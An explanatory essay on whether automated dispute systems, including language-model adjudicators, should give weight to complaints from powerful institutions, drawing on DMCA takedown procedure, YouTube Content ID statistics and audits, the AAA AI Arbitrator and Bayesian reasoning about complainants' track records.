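# How automated dispute systems should weigh complaints from powerful institutions

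## Automated dispute decisions and the parties to them

Automated adjudication means deciding a dispute between two parties wholly or mainly by software. Video platforms use it for copyright complaints, social networks for suspended accounts, and banks for payments that look like fraud. The complaining party is often an institutional complainant, meaning a company, public body or other organisation, usually with more money, staff and experience than the other side. The respondent, the person or organisation that the complaint targets, is often an individual. Whether this difference should affect the outcome is a separate question from whether it does. The answers to both depend on what "powerful" means and which step of the procedure is being examined.

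Suppose a guitar teacher posts a twelve-minute lesson on a famous song, with twenty seconds of the original recording playing while she explains the chord changes. A large record label complains. The platform gives the case file to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write prose, and tells it to decide whether the video stays up. The file contains a complaint on the label's letterhead, a link to the video, and three lines from the teacher saying the clip is educational.

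The label probably owns the recording and can easily prove it. The teacher probably has no licence and may well concede that. The open question is whether the law allowed her to use the clip anyway. In the United States, fair use permits some unlicensed copying, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* lists teaching among the activities that may qualify. A court looks at the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. The label may know more than the teacher about that market, but in that case it can produce the figures, and its size gives the model no evidence about any of the four factors.

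In August 2025 the music educator Rick Beato objected to a series of Universal Music Group claims against his YouTube channel. Jacobs reported in *YouTube copyright fight* that some of the claims were over videos that had been online for years. Slashdot's *Rick Beato vs UMG* quotes him as saying that three clips of under a minute each could bring his channel to three copyright strikes within four days. He regards all the videos as fair use, though this is his position and not a court's finding. A claim can also cost a respondent money even if the video stays up. Berklee's *Fair Play* profiles a guitar teacher with 505,000 subscribers who does not count on advertising income, because rights holders can take it whenever YouTube's software finds their song in a lesson.

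### The five steps of a dispute

Most disputes of this sort pass through a claim, a first decision, a notice to the respondent, a reply and an appeal. The names and forms vary by setting.

| Step | Copyright takedown | Account appeal | Fraud flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A label alleges that a video infringes its copyright | A platform, often after reports from others, alleges that a user broke its rules | A bank's software scores a payment as probable fraud |
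| First decision | The platform removes the video | The platform suspends the account | The bank blocks the payment or freezes the account |
| Notice | The uploader learns who complained and about which work | The user gets a message naming the rule | The customer gets a text message, or finds the card declined |
| Reply | The uploader sends a counter-notice | The user explains and asks for the account back | The customer confirms the payment and shows what it was for |
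| Appeal | Further review, or a court | A second reviewer, or an outside body | The bank's complaints staff, then an ombudsman or a court |

In all three columns, the respondent responds only after the first decision has taken effect, so that decision rests on one side's account. The columns differ in who makes the accusation and who decides it. A record label that complains about a video does not run the platform, but a bank that flags a payment or a platform that suspends a user under its own rules both makes the accusation and decides it. What the respondent can demand at the last step depends on local law and the contract.

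Penalties from separate disputes can also add up. Under YouTube's *Copyright strike basics*, a valid removal request puts a strike on the uploader's channel, and at three strikes YouTube may terminate the account. According to YouTube's *Submit a copyright removal request*, the claimant can choose to have a request take effect only after seven days, which gives the uploader time to act and avoid the strike.

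### Notice and counter-notice in US copyright law

Many takedown systems are modeled on section 512 of the US copyright statute, which Congress added through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Under section 512, a host that stores its users' material owes no damages for their infringements if it meets several conditions, including removing material "expeditiously" after a proper complaint. The U.S. Copyright Office stresses that compliance is voluntary, so a host may ignore a notice and risk being held liable in court. Some other countries have adopted similar systems.

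The complainant begins by sending a written notice to the host's designated agent. The notice must carry a signature and contact details, identify the copyrighted work, and identify the offending material well enough for the host to find it. The sender must also state a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law authorises the use. Finally, the sender must affirm that the information is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that they may act for the owner. Under Title 17 of the U.S. Code, the perjury penalty applies only to the claim of authority, so a lawyer who truthfully claims to represent a label but is wrong about fair use has not committed perjury.

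The host then removes the material and promptly takes reasonable steps to tell the uploader. If the uploader objects, she sends a counter-notice identifying what the host removed and where it appeared. In it, she swears under penalty of perjury that she believes in good faith that the material was removed by mistake or misidentification. She also gives her name, address and telephone number, consents to the jurisdiction of a federal court, and agrees to accept legal papers from the complainant. The host forwards a copy to the complainant and must restore the material ten to fourteen business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the complainant first reports that it has filed a lawsuit to stop the infringement.

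If the host receives the guitar teacher's counter-notice on a Wednesday, her lesson comes back two weeks later at the earliest, even if the complaint was baseless. If the label sues within that window, the host has no duty to restore the lesson. Such lawsuits are uncommon. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals* reports that fewer than 1% of counter-notices on YouTube in 2021 led to one.

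The statute does not require the host to decide who is right at any stage. The host removes material after a notice and restores it after a counter-notice, unless the complainant sues. The statute does not distinguish complainants by size, so a lone photographer fills in the same form as a record label. Either side is liable for damages if it knowingly makes a material misrepresentation, but not if it is merely careless. The host, however, has an incentive to remove material, because leaving it up risks its legal protection, while removing it in good faith carries no liability as long as the host follows the counter-notice steps. WILMap's *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo* (2016), a summary of research by Jennifer Urban and colleagues, reports that most of the smaller hosts they interviewed removed material even when they doubted the claim.

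Platforms can add their own check. YouTube reviews whether each request is complete and "appears valid", and may ask the claimant to confirm that they considered fair use. The phrase "appears valid" leaves room for judgement, and software can now make some of those judgements.

### Rules, matching and language models

A fixed rule ties a result to a condition. Examples are YouTube's three-strike limit and a form that rejects any unsigned notice. The result doesn't depend on the parties' names, but it does depend on what other people have submitted, so a complainant with the staff to send many notices can alone push a respondent over a strike limit, as Beato feared.

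YouTube's Content ID checks uploads against reference files that rights holders supply, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed Nearly 1.5 Billion Content ID Claims in 2021* (2022). *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* (Van der Sar, 2026) reports that the volume of claims has since grown to a record. A match shows that the teacher's video contains the label's recording, but not that using twenty seconds of it in a lesson is unlawful. If she disputes the claim, the label, her opponent, makes the first decision on her dispute. Under the procedure in YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, it has 30 days to release the claim, uphold it or send a formal removal request, and the claim expires if it does nothing. If the label upholds the claim and the teacher challenges it again, the label must file a full DMCA notice to continue,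 according to Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube's Copyright Transparency Report*.

A language model can address the question that matching leaves open because it can read the teacher's explanation and compare it with the four factors. It also reads everything else in the case file, including status cues, which are details that signal a party's size, rank or reputation. For example, it reads the label's letterhead in the same stream of text as the label's argument.

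The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit body that administers private dispute proceedings, launched its AI Arbitrator, a system of this kind, on 3 November 2025. *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the AAA's launch statement, limits the system to two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses. The AAA trained it on past construction awards and refined it with examples that experts had labelled. Both parties must agree to its use.

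The American Arbitration Association (AAA) describes the procedure on its *AI Arbitrator* page. Each party submits its position, evidence and legal authorities. The system summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries. The system then analyses the key issues and drafts an award, but the parties see neither the analysis nor the draft. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and issues the final award. Whether this counts as a decision "mainly" by software depends on how often the arbitrator departs from the draft. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not produced its first award by March 2026, so until then there was nothing to measure. The AAA advertises savings of 20–25% in time and 35% or more in cost. These figures go back at least to its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, which attributed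 them to early testing before the launch, so they are not results from decided cases.

In mid-2026 the scope was still limited to two-party, documents-only construction cases, with other case types expected later in the year. Two construction firms that both opt in may be fairly well matched. The parties would be less evenly matched in consumer and employment disputes, where one side is usually a company and the other a single person. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, the AAA plans to expand into those disputes eventually.

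### Five meanings of a powerful complainant

The label in the guitar case has a known name, legal authority over the recording, perhaps a good track record, access to a special channel, and the resources to argue well. These attributes often occur together, and people confuse them, but a party can have some without the others. An unknown songwriter has full authority over her own song but no reputation. An impostor who types the label's name into a web form benefits from its reputation without having any authority.

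A well-known name on a complaint is, at most, evidence of who sent it, and only after someone has verified the sender. It makes sense to confirm the sender's identity and then ignore the name when judging whether the clip was lawful.

Legal authority is different because the rules make it relevant. Section 512 allows complaints only from the copyright owner or the owner's agent. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that someone who appears in a photograph but did not take it usually cannot send a notice. A decision-maker therefore has to check authority and give it the effect the rule provides. The label's authority gives it the right to complain. A court's removal order has a much greater effect, and the platform should check that the order is genuine and covers the material, without retrying the case.

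A complainant's track record, meaning the measured share of its past claims of a given kind that proved valid, can count as evidence about the claim itself. A label might be right almost every time it says that a recording is its own but wrong much more often about fair use, and its record on ownership would then be little evidence about the guitar lesson. Dispute systems should therefore measure this sort of power separately for each kind of claim. European law gives some complainants a related status as trusted flaggers, whose notices platforms must handle with priority.

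A special channel affects a dispute before anyone weighs evidence. YouTube's transparency report for the second half of 2022 describes a web form open to everyone, a matching tool open to over 2.5 million channels, and Content ID, open to about 9,000 partners. To use Content ID, a rights holder must show a need for a tool at that scale, an understanding of copyright, and the resources to run a complex system. These conditions are defensible, since a bad reference file can block many innocent videos, but they also make admission depend partly on wealth. According to WILMap, some hosts have gone further and let "trusted" senders delete material directly, with no formal notice, no message to the user and no review. Training a model to be fair doesn't help with claims that never reach it, so the remedy has to lie in the terms of access: who gets in, who checks the removals, and how abuse is penalized.

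Resources to argue well are the hardest of the five to deal with, because a well-prepared claim is often better supported. If the label attaches proof of ownership and a price list for short clips, the model should count both, because marking them down for being professional would penalise the label for providing evidence. It makes more sense to help the teacher, for instance by asking her the questions a lawyer would have told her to address: why she needed the recording, why she used that much of it, and whether anyone would watch the lesson instead of buying the song.

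Experience with these systems can also give a party an advantage. The AAA sells a companion tool, the Resolution Simulator, which takes one party's submission and returns a simulated, non-binding decision. Quinn Emanuel describes it as using the same analytical reasoning as the AI Arbitrator. A party with a single dispute can rehearse it, but a repeat player, which takes part in many similar disputes, can also apply what it learns from each to the next. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* expects companies with repeatable disputes to run pilots and track their results.

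### Deference and automatic sympathy

Deference means giving a claim more weight than its evidence supports because of who makes it. In the guitar case, a model defers if it upholds the removal because it assumes a label's legal department must know copyright law. The opposite error is automatic sympathy, where the model keeps the lesson up because a teacher is facing a corporation. If the "lesson" were instead an entire album with one spoken sentence at the start, the label would be plainly right. Its size would be no reason to doubt it, and a ruling against it would also hurt a songwriter who lives on royalties from that album.

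Small complainants are not always honest either. The research that WILMap summarises found many doubtful notices both from large commercial senders and from individuals and small businesses, whose notices were doubtful more often. The two samples came from different Google search services, so the comparison is rough. Hosts also told the researchers that some people used takedown notices to harass competitors or silence critics, which does not require much money.

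A count of wins can also hide both errors when they occur together. Suppose a platform wrongly removes ten lessons at the request of labels and wrongly leaves up ten pirated albums out of sympathy for the uploaders. All twenty decisions were wrong, but the count would make the system look impartial because each side won ten times.

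## How takedown systems treat large rights holders

A platform usually loses little by taking down a lawful video, but it may lose a lawsuit by leaving up an unlawful one. US courts can award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). If the guitar teacher's lesson would earn the platform $5 in advertising, removing it is cheaper once the chance of losing a lawsuit exceeds 1 in 150, even at the smallest award and before lawyers' fees.

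A complainant's size affects how likely it is to sue. A major label employs lawyers and can afford a lawsuit, while an unknown songwriter probably can't. A platform that cared only about cost would therefore in effect defer more to the label, even if it thought the two complaints were equally well founded.

### What Cox v. Sony changed

A platform faces these damages only if it is liable for its users' infringements, and US courts recognise two main grounds for such liability. Vicarious liability applies to a business that profits directly from an infringement and declines to use its power to stop it. Contributory infringement covers encouraging or helping someone else to infringe. Until 2026, lower courts held that a business could be liable for contributory infringement if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. A complaint gave the platform that knowledge, so ignoring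 one was risky.

Cox Communications, an American internet provider, received at least 163,148 copyright complaints in two years and disconnected 32 subscribers for infringement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. Sony and other music companies sued, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. Seven justices joined an opinion holding that a provider commits contributory infringement only if it induced the infringement or offers a service tailored to it, so knowing about the infringement is not enough.

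Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but objected that the majority's rule was too broad. She argued that internet providers now face no realistic prospect of liability for their users and so have little reason to follow the DMCA's procedures. The majority answered that the DMCA gives providers a defence and does not itself make anyone liable.

The ruling weakens the incentive to remove material but doesn't abolish it. The Congressional Research Service expects copyright owners to find it harder to win against online platforms generally, not only internet providers. Vicarious liability survives, though the appeals court had cleared Cox on that ground because its subscribers paid the same flat fee whatever they did online. A video platform sells advertising on individual videos and can delete any of them, so its position looks weaker than Cox's, but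 a court would have to decide that. European law also encourages removal. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026), a study of YouTube, explains that the platform can escape liability in the EU only by trying to license works, filtering uploads, responding quickly to notices and preventing repeat uploads.

### Questionable notices in 2013

The best-known study of how platforms respond to these incentives is now old. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield interviewed or surveyed nearly three dozen platforms and notice senders, and found that many platforms erred towards removal because they didn't want to risk the company over a marginal dispute. They also examined takedown requests in Lumen, a public archive to which Google and a few other companies send the notices they receive.

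The archive held 108 million requests from May to October 2013. The researchers drew a random sample of 1,826 and, with a team of law students, compared each request with its target by hand. In 4.2% of cases, the target plainly was not the work named in the request. One request on behalf of the singer Usher targeted a film called *The House of Usher*, and one on behalf of HBO's series *Girls* targeted an episode of *New Girl*. In 28.4% of cases, the request's validity was clearly open to question, for example because of a possible fair use or a failure to identify the work properly. A person should have looked more closely at these requests, though some may have been sound.

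Most of the senders were large or worked for large clients. Agents sent 92% of the sampled requests, and over 95% came through Google's programme for trusted senders. Google's reported removal rate at the time was 97.5%. If that rate held for the sampled requests, Google accepted about 26 questionable requests for every 100 it received, even if every request it refused was questionable.

The sample comes from an archive in which 99.8% of requests went to Google Web Search and none went to YouTube. Urban and colleagues say the results do not extend to all notice sending. More than two-thirds of the sampled requests targeted torrent or file-search sites, which people often use for piracy, and very few targeted anything like a guitar lesson. Removing a link from search results also harms an uploader less than deleting her video.

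The objection rules out any estimate of how many YouTube videos came down wrongly. It does not affect the interviews, which covered many kinds of platform and did not depend on the archive, or the finding about Google Web Search. There, a 4.2% mismatch rate implies roughly 4.5 million misdirected requests in six months, with a margin of error from 2 million to 7 million. If anything, the error rates are probably too low, because reviewers could no longer see the disputed material in 26% of cases and assumed those requests were valid unless something else suggested otherwise.

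Requests from small senders were questionable more often. In a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google Image Search, mostly from individuals and small businesses, 70.2% were questionable. One person sent more than half of the requests. Without that sender, the share was 36.8%, still higher than for the mostly corporate requests to Web Search.

### Acceptance rates today

Between January and June 2026, rights holders asked Microsoft to remove 254.7 million links from Bing search results, and Microsoft accepted 99.71% of them, according to its *Copyright Content Removal Requests*. The period includes three months after the Cox ruling, so Microsoft plainly did not stop complying. A half-year average could still hide a smaller change. The figure also excludes requests that Microsoft rejected as noncompliant in a preliminary review, so the true share of refusals is higher.

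Google Search's acceptance rate for takedown requests depends on how it is calculated. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports that Google processed more than five billion requests in 2025 and removed about 54% of the links. Another 35% pointed to pages not in Google's index, which Google blocked from appearing later. About 8% repeated earlier requests, and Google took no action on roughly 3%. Excluding the repeats and the unindexed pages, Google removed about 95% of the remaining links. Counting the blocked pages as acceptances raises the rate to about 97%.

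None of these percentages measures accuracy. Let *V* be the share of requests that are valid, *a* the share of valid requests that a platform accepts, and *b* the share of invalid requests that it accepts. The acceptance rate is then

*Va* + (1 − *V*)*b*.

Microsoft's 99.71% acceptance rate could result from exactly that share of requests being valid and its reviewers making no mistakes. It could also result if 30% of requests were invalid and reviewers approved almost all of those too. A high rate can be deserved, as the record of Link-Busters, a company that works for major book publishers, suggests. It sent Google more than 3.2 billion requests in 2025, and TorrentFreak credits it with a good record because it concentrates on sites that distribute pirated books.

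A high acceptance rate doesn't show that a platform defers to large companies. To show deference, researchers would need to find that the platform accepts invalid requests from large companies more often than equally bad requests from individuals. Published totals can't show this because they don't identify the invalid requests, but researchers can plant test cases whose correct outcome they already know. The little evidence on sender status in the older data points slightly against deference. Urban and colleagues cite research by Daniel Seng, who found that Google removed 96.2% of the links its trusted senders reported, compared with 97.5% overall. But trusted senders may have complained about different material, so these figures don't settle whether Google deferred to them.

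Being well known seems to help respondents as well as complainants. Every year some rights holders ask Google to remove links to Wikipedia, the *New York Times* or government websites. According to TorrentFreak, Google usually catches these mistakes if the site has a certain audience and reputation. A little-known music teacher's website would get less protection from the same mistake.

### Who gets which tool on YouTube

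YouTube offers two tools between its public web form and Content ID. The Copyright Match Tool finds possible copies automatically, and YouTube gives it to channels in its partner programme and to others with a short history of takedowns. The Enterprise Webform is for Content ID partners and a small number of other rights holders and anti-piracy firms. Its users still have to search for the videos and file requests themselves.

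Content ID is YouTube's most powerful copyright tool and the hardest to get. Van der Sar reports that 7,626 rights holders had access to it in 2025 and 4,454 used it, compared with 295,531 who filed requests through the public form. Those 4,454 rights holders accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on the site. YouTube regularly reviews partners' access and sometimes moves a partner to a less powerful tool.

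A small rights holder can still use Content ID indirectly. Music distributors and rights-management firms will register an independent musician's recordings and handle claims for her, usually for a fee or a share of the income. She may reasonably decide that the expected income is too small to justify the cost. YouTube publishes no list of participants that would let researchers tell how many rights holders stay out by choice and how many are excluded.

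### How a Content ID claim is made and decided

A record label gives YouTube a reference file, usually the recording itself. It states which rights it owns and in which countries, and chooses whether to block other people's matching videos, collect their advertising income or only track their views. Rights holders chose to collect the income in over 90% of claims in 2025. YouTube does not ask when a copyright expires, so the label has to update the entry when a work becomes free to use.

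The software first searches each upload for a matching recording and, if it finds none, for a matching melody. When the guitar teacher uploads her lesson, YouTube can warn her about the match before she publishes, and she can cut the clip or dispute the claim. If she does neither, the label's chosen policy takes effect without anyone considering whether twenty seconds of a song in a lesson is fair use.

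If an uploader disputes a record label's claim on YouTube, the label has 30 days to review the objection. If the label reinstates the claim, the uploader can appeal. The label then has seven days to drop the claim or send a formal removal request, which can put a copyright strike on the uploader's channel. YouTube holds the video's advertising income during the dispute and pays it to whichever side wins. If the claim blocks the video, the uploader may be able to skip the dispute and appeal immediately.

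The label therefore judges its own case twice before anyone else has to look at it, which breaks one of the oldest rules of fair procedure. YouTube defends this by saying that it is not a court, and that claimants and uploaders are almost always best placed to work out who has the rights. That is a good reason to ask the label whether it sold the teacher a licence, since it can check its records. But the argument is weak when the question is fair use, because the label has no special knowledge of the teacher's purpose and has a financial interest in the answer.

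### What happened to disputes

Rights holders made about 2.5 billion Content ID claims in 2025, and uploaders disputed 12.8 million of them, or 0.51%. That low rate is weak evidence that the other claims were right, because uploaders may not notice a claim, may not care about the money, or may be afraid to object. Uploaders won about 8.7 million of the disputes, or 67.42%.

These victories don't establish that the claims were false. Arnórsson and colleagues point out that uploaders typically won because the rights holder released the claim or missed the 30-day deadline. They cite a small study by Berkowitz (2023) in which uploaders won all 29 disputes. Rights holders approved eight of the disputes, and the other 21 claims lapsed. A company with millions of claims may find it cheaper to ignore a dispute than to investigate it, even when its claim is valid. In the remaining third of disputes,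 the rights holder rejected the objection to its own claim, so those outcomes are equally weak evidence of whether the claim was valid.

According to YouTube, rights holders rejected 1.4 million disputes in the second half of 2023, and in 94% of those cases the uploader took the matter no further. Some uploaders presumably accepted that they were wrong, but others may have had a good case and been unwilling to risk a strike. Uploaders won 54% of appeals, including appeals filed without a prior dispute. In 2025, according to Van der Sar, uploaders who challenged a rejection won 75% of the time.

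Rights holders often reject an objection and then give way on appeal, perhaps because the later step is riskier for them. Reinstating a claim takes little effort, but a formal removal request falls under the DMCA, which penalizes knowing misrepresentation. Uploaders who appeal probably also have stronger cases than those who drop out, so the 75% figure can't be applied to everyone whose dispute failed.

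In 2025, 10,698 claims, about one in every 234,000, reached the stage at which the rights holder has to go to court to keep the video down. Fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

### Invalid and abusive requests by tool

YouTube's figures on its tools for requesting removal suggest that a smaller share of requests from large, professional senders are invalid or abusive. Reviewers reject a request as invalid if, for example, it omits required information or concerns a trademark. They class it as abusive if they think the sender deliberately made a false claim of ownership. The table covers July to December 2023.

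| Tool | Typical users | Removed | Rejected as invalid | Rejected as abusive | Removals that drew a counter-notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web form | Anyone | 86.30% | 6.48% | 6.17% | 7.5% |
| Copyright Match Tool | Channels and rights holders whose work others occasionally repost | 94.93% | 4.04% | 0.96% | 1.8% |
| Enterprise Webform | Content ID partners and some anti-piracy firms | 98.60% | 1.34% | 0.00% | 1.5% |

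In 2025, YouTube's reviewers still classed more than 6% of web-form removal requests as likely false claims of ownership, over ten times the rate for the other removal tools. Some of these senders pretend to be a celebrity or a large company, which is a reason to verify a sender's identity before giving it any weight. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) describes continuing misuse of DMCA notices sent to the company, which owns WordPress.com, and reports that bad actors increasingly use AI to exploit the system.

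Part of the difference between the tools comes from selection. YouTube offers the restricted tools to senders with a demonstrated need and can withdraw them, so the worst senders end up on the public form. The type of tool is also an imperfect guide to a sender's size, because large companies can use the public form, and YouTube mentions companies that abuse its tools to stifle criticism of their products. Reviewers may check a familiar sender's claims less closely, in which case some false claims would appear in the table as valid removals. The lower rate of counter-notices is some evidence against this, but uploaders may be less willing to fight a large company.

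The figures also reflect ownership and paperwork more than fair use. YouTube refused 0.42% of web-form requests because of a copyright exception such as fair use, and 0.06% of those sent through the Enterprise Webform. Large senders may consider exceptions more carefully before they complain, or YouTube may question them less often. So a record label's near-perfect score in this table would be weak evidence that its complaint about the guitar lesson was correct.

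Uploaders do much worse than complainants when they file forms. YouTube forwarded only 21.4% of the counter-notices it received about removals in the same six months, and rejected 75.8%. Many were certainly defective. A common mistake is saying that the video credits the copyright owner, which is not the same as having permission. But a counter-notice has to explain the uploader's right to use the material, and people filing one for the first time are likely to do it badly, while a company that sends thousands of notices has already learned what the form requires.

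The table leaves out Content ID, where nearly all the activity happens. YouTube's published figures for Content ID count disputes and their outcomes, so they don't include wrongful claims that nobody disputes. In YouTube's own example of a bad reference file, a news channel uploaded public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover as its own, which led to claims against other channels using the same footage, including NASA's.

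### An audit of Content ID

Arnórsson and colleagues looked for errors that nobody disputes by uploading music whose legal status they already knew. Their videos were private and showed a blank screen, but Content ID scanned them as usual. The paper is a preliminary conference draft from July 2026, marked not for citation, so its figures may change. An earlier public abstract, *Out of Tune?* by Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, gives the same two main error rates, both 45%.

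The larger test used 4,000 copyrighted recordings, sampled from Spotify playlists across genres and levels of popularity. The researchers uploaded a 30-second extract of each in December 2023. Content ID flagged 2,186 and missed 1,814 (45.4%). It identified the right work for 97.9% of the recordings it flagged.

The other test used 790 classical recordings that nobody should have been able to claim. The composers' copyrights had expired, and the performers had released the recordings under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse them. YouTube's policies exclude such recordings from Content ID, but the system still flagged 359 of them, also 45.4%. The claims usually identified the right composition but always the wrong recording. A 1960s performance of a Bach suite might match a 2010 recording by someone else, because two musicians playing the same score can sound much alike.

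This second 45.4% is the share of unclaimable recordings that received a flag. The share of flags that are wrong could be far lower. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 uploads contained protected music and 100 contained music like the classical sample. At the audit's rates, Content ID would flag about 492 of the protected uploads and 45 of the others, so about 8% of its flags would be wrong. The classical sample was also mostly chamber and piano music, where confusion between recordings is especially likely.

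The researchers checked how much of the first error rate came from software that failed to recognise the sound. They estimated an effective enforcement rate, using

(share of flags naming the right work × share of uploads flagged) ÷ *α*,

where *α* is the chance that the software detects a recording it already has on file. Earlier research by Google engineers suggests a value between 0.90 and 0.997. With 97.9% and 54.65% in the numerator, the result lies between 53.7% and 59.5%. Even on the most pessimistic assumption about the software, about 40% of the detectable uses received no correct flag, so most of the gap must have some other cause.

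#### Major and independent labels

Whether Content ID flags a recording depends partly on who owns it. It flagged about 90% of recordings from the three major label groups, Universal, Sony and Warner, and 51% of those from independent labels. Major-label recordings tend to be more popular, so Arnórsson and colleagues also compared recordings of average popularity, adjusting for country of registration. In that comparison, the rates were about 90% for the majors and 57.6% for independents.

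Moving from the least to the most popular recording raised the chance of a flag by about 67 percentage points for an independent label, but by only about 25 for a major. The majors seem to have registered nearly everything they own, including recordings that hardly anyone plays, while independent recordings get reliable protection mainly once they are popular.

Missing reference files explain this gap better than prejudice does. All 4,000 recordings were under copyright, so a perfectly accurate system would have flagged every one, but the software flagged too few of the independents' recordings. It compares sounds and cannot flag a recording for which it has no reference file. A label may lack a file because YouTube refused it access, because its distributor registered only part of its catalogue, or because the label chose not to register. The audit cannot separate these causes, and some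 of them involve no unfairness by YouTube.

The effect on disputes is still large. The guitar teacher will very probably face a claim if she plays a clip from a major label's recording, but there is a good chance that she won't if the clip is from an obscure independent release, even though the legal question about her lesson is the same. The major's advantage here is that its complaint is made automatically. Judging complaints more carefully would not correct this, because the system can't judge complaints that nobody files.

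#### False claims and the limits of wider access

The major labels made a minority of the claims against the classical recordings. Universal, Sony and Warner appeared as record labels in 21, 6 and 2 of the 417 claims, and Universal's publishing arm appeared in another 40. One other claimant appeared in 81, about a fifth of the total. Some of the information behind its claims was plainly wrong. For example, a piece Haydn composed over two centuries ago carried the name of Béla Bartók, who died in 1945. The researchers consider the pattern consistent with false claims of copyright over works that are free to use. The mismatched recordings explain many of the other wrongful flags, so this claimant doesn't account for all of them, although the public abstract attributes them to "copyright trolls".

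Rights holders also claim works in countries where the copyright has expired. The researchers tested 630 compositions that were under copyright in the EU, some of which were free to use in the United States. Where the American copyright had expired, 49% of the claims still covered the United States, compared with 62% where it was in force. Among works by the same composer, the difference shrank to between six and nine percentage points. Rights holders appear to set the countries for a composer or a whole catalogue at once, without checking each piece, and YouTube accepts what they enter.

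Given these results, widening access to Content ID would be risky on its own. It would help independent musicians whose recordings the software now misses, but it would also let more people make automated false claims, which YouTube's checks have not stopped existing partners from making. Arnórsson and colleagues suggest several alternatives, including published admission criteria with a right of appeal, and rules for the distributors that sell indirect access. They also propose separating detection from enforcement. Small rights holders, such as independent songwriters, could use the matching software to find their recordings, but anyone, including a large label, would have to pass a stricter ownership check before blocking a video or taking its income.

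## How much a complainant's track record should count

If a complainant has usually been right before, it is more likely to be right this time, unless something sets the new claim apart from the old ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is valid with the probability that it isn't. A complainant whose past claims were valid 80% of the time starts with odds of 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. The rule is then

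odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is valid, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is invalid.

Suppose two companies each complain about a video that uses their music. Company A's past claims were valid 98% of the time, and company B's 80%. Each respondent produces an emailed licence that permits the use. Some such licences are forged or cover a different recording, but a respondent is 50 times more likely to produce one if the claim is false than if it is valid. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/50.

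| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | 98% | 80% |
| Odds before the licence | 49 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Odds after the licence | 0.98 to 1 | 0.08 to 1 |
| Probability that the claim is valid | 49.5% | 7.4% |

B's respondent is very likely to win, while A's respondent, with the same document, has an even chance. To bring the probability down to 7.4%, A's respondent would need evidence about 12 times as strong. If A is also the larger company, the person facing the larger opponent has to prove more.

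The extra weight comes from A's measured accuracy, not its name, so it isn't deference. Anyone who objects to the result has to dispute the numbers behind it or give a reason not to act on it.

A company's track record matters less as the platform learns more about the case. The platform could ask each company to look up the licence in its own files. If a confirmed licence were 5,000 times more likely when the claim is false than when it is true, A's claim would be about 1% probable and B's about 0.1%, a difference too small to change any sensible decision.

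### Why an average record misleads in a disputed case

The 98% covers all of A's claims, most of which nobody disputes. A claim reaches a decision-maker only if the respondent disputes it, and people dispute invalid claims more often than valid ones. Suppose A makes 100,000 claims, of which 98,000 are valid, and respondents dispute one in 500 of the valid claims (196) and one in five of the invalid ones (400). A is then right in 196 of 596 disputes, or 33%.

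Van der Sar's 2025 Content ID figures suggest how wide this gap can be. Uploaders disputed 0.51% of claims and won about 67% of those disputes. If every undisputed claim counts as valid and every dispute that the uploader won counts as an invalid claim, 99.65% of all claims were valid, or odds of 288 to 1. Among disputed claims alone, about 33% were valid, or odds of roughly 1 to 2. The choice of starting point changes the odds by a factor of about 600, so it matters far more than the licence in the example. A system can start from the overall record and treat the objection as evidence. If it starts from the record in disputed cases instead, it must not count the objection again.

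Rights holders let some disputed claims lapse, which makes their track records hard to measure. A company that faces 1,000 disputes, upholds 400 of its claims, releases 200 and lets 400 lapse has a record of 40% if lapses count as errors and 67% if they are excluded. Neither figure is a true record, partly because both assume that the company was right about the 400 claims it upheld. A complainant that ignores an objection should lose the case, since the respondent can't wait forever. But a platform that wants to know who was right has to check a sample of lapsed claims itself.

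When people are deterred from contesting complaints, the complainant's track record looks better than it should. According to YouTube, 81,833 appeals failed in the second half of 2023, and in 84% of those cases the uploader cancelled the appeal or deleted the video before any copyright removal, in some cases perhaps only to avoid a strike. YouTube also tells uploaders in *Dispute a Content ID claim* that they can't cancel a dispute after submitting it, which may put off a nervous person with a sound objection. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, argued after YouTube's first transparency report that dissatisfied users can't make themselves heard by leaving, because the site has no real rival.

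Counting unchallenged claims as valid favours large complainants if people are more afraid to challenge them. Suppose a small record label and a large one are each wrong in 10% of their claims. Half of the people wrongly accused by the small label fight back and win, but only a tenth of those wrongly accused by the large label do. The small label's record is then 95% and the large label's is 99%, so the large label appears to be wrong a fifth as often, although the two are equally accurate.

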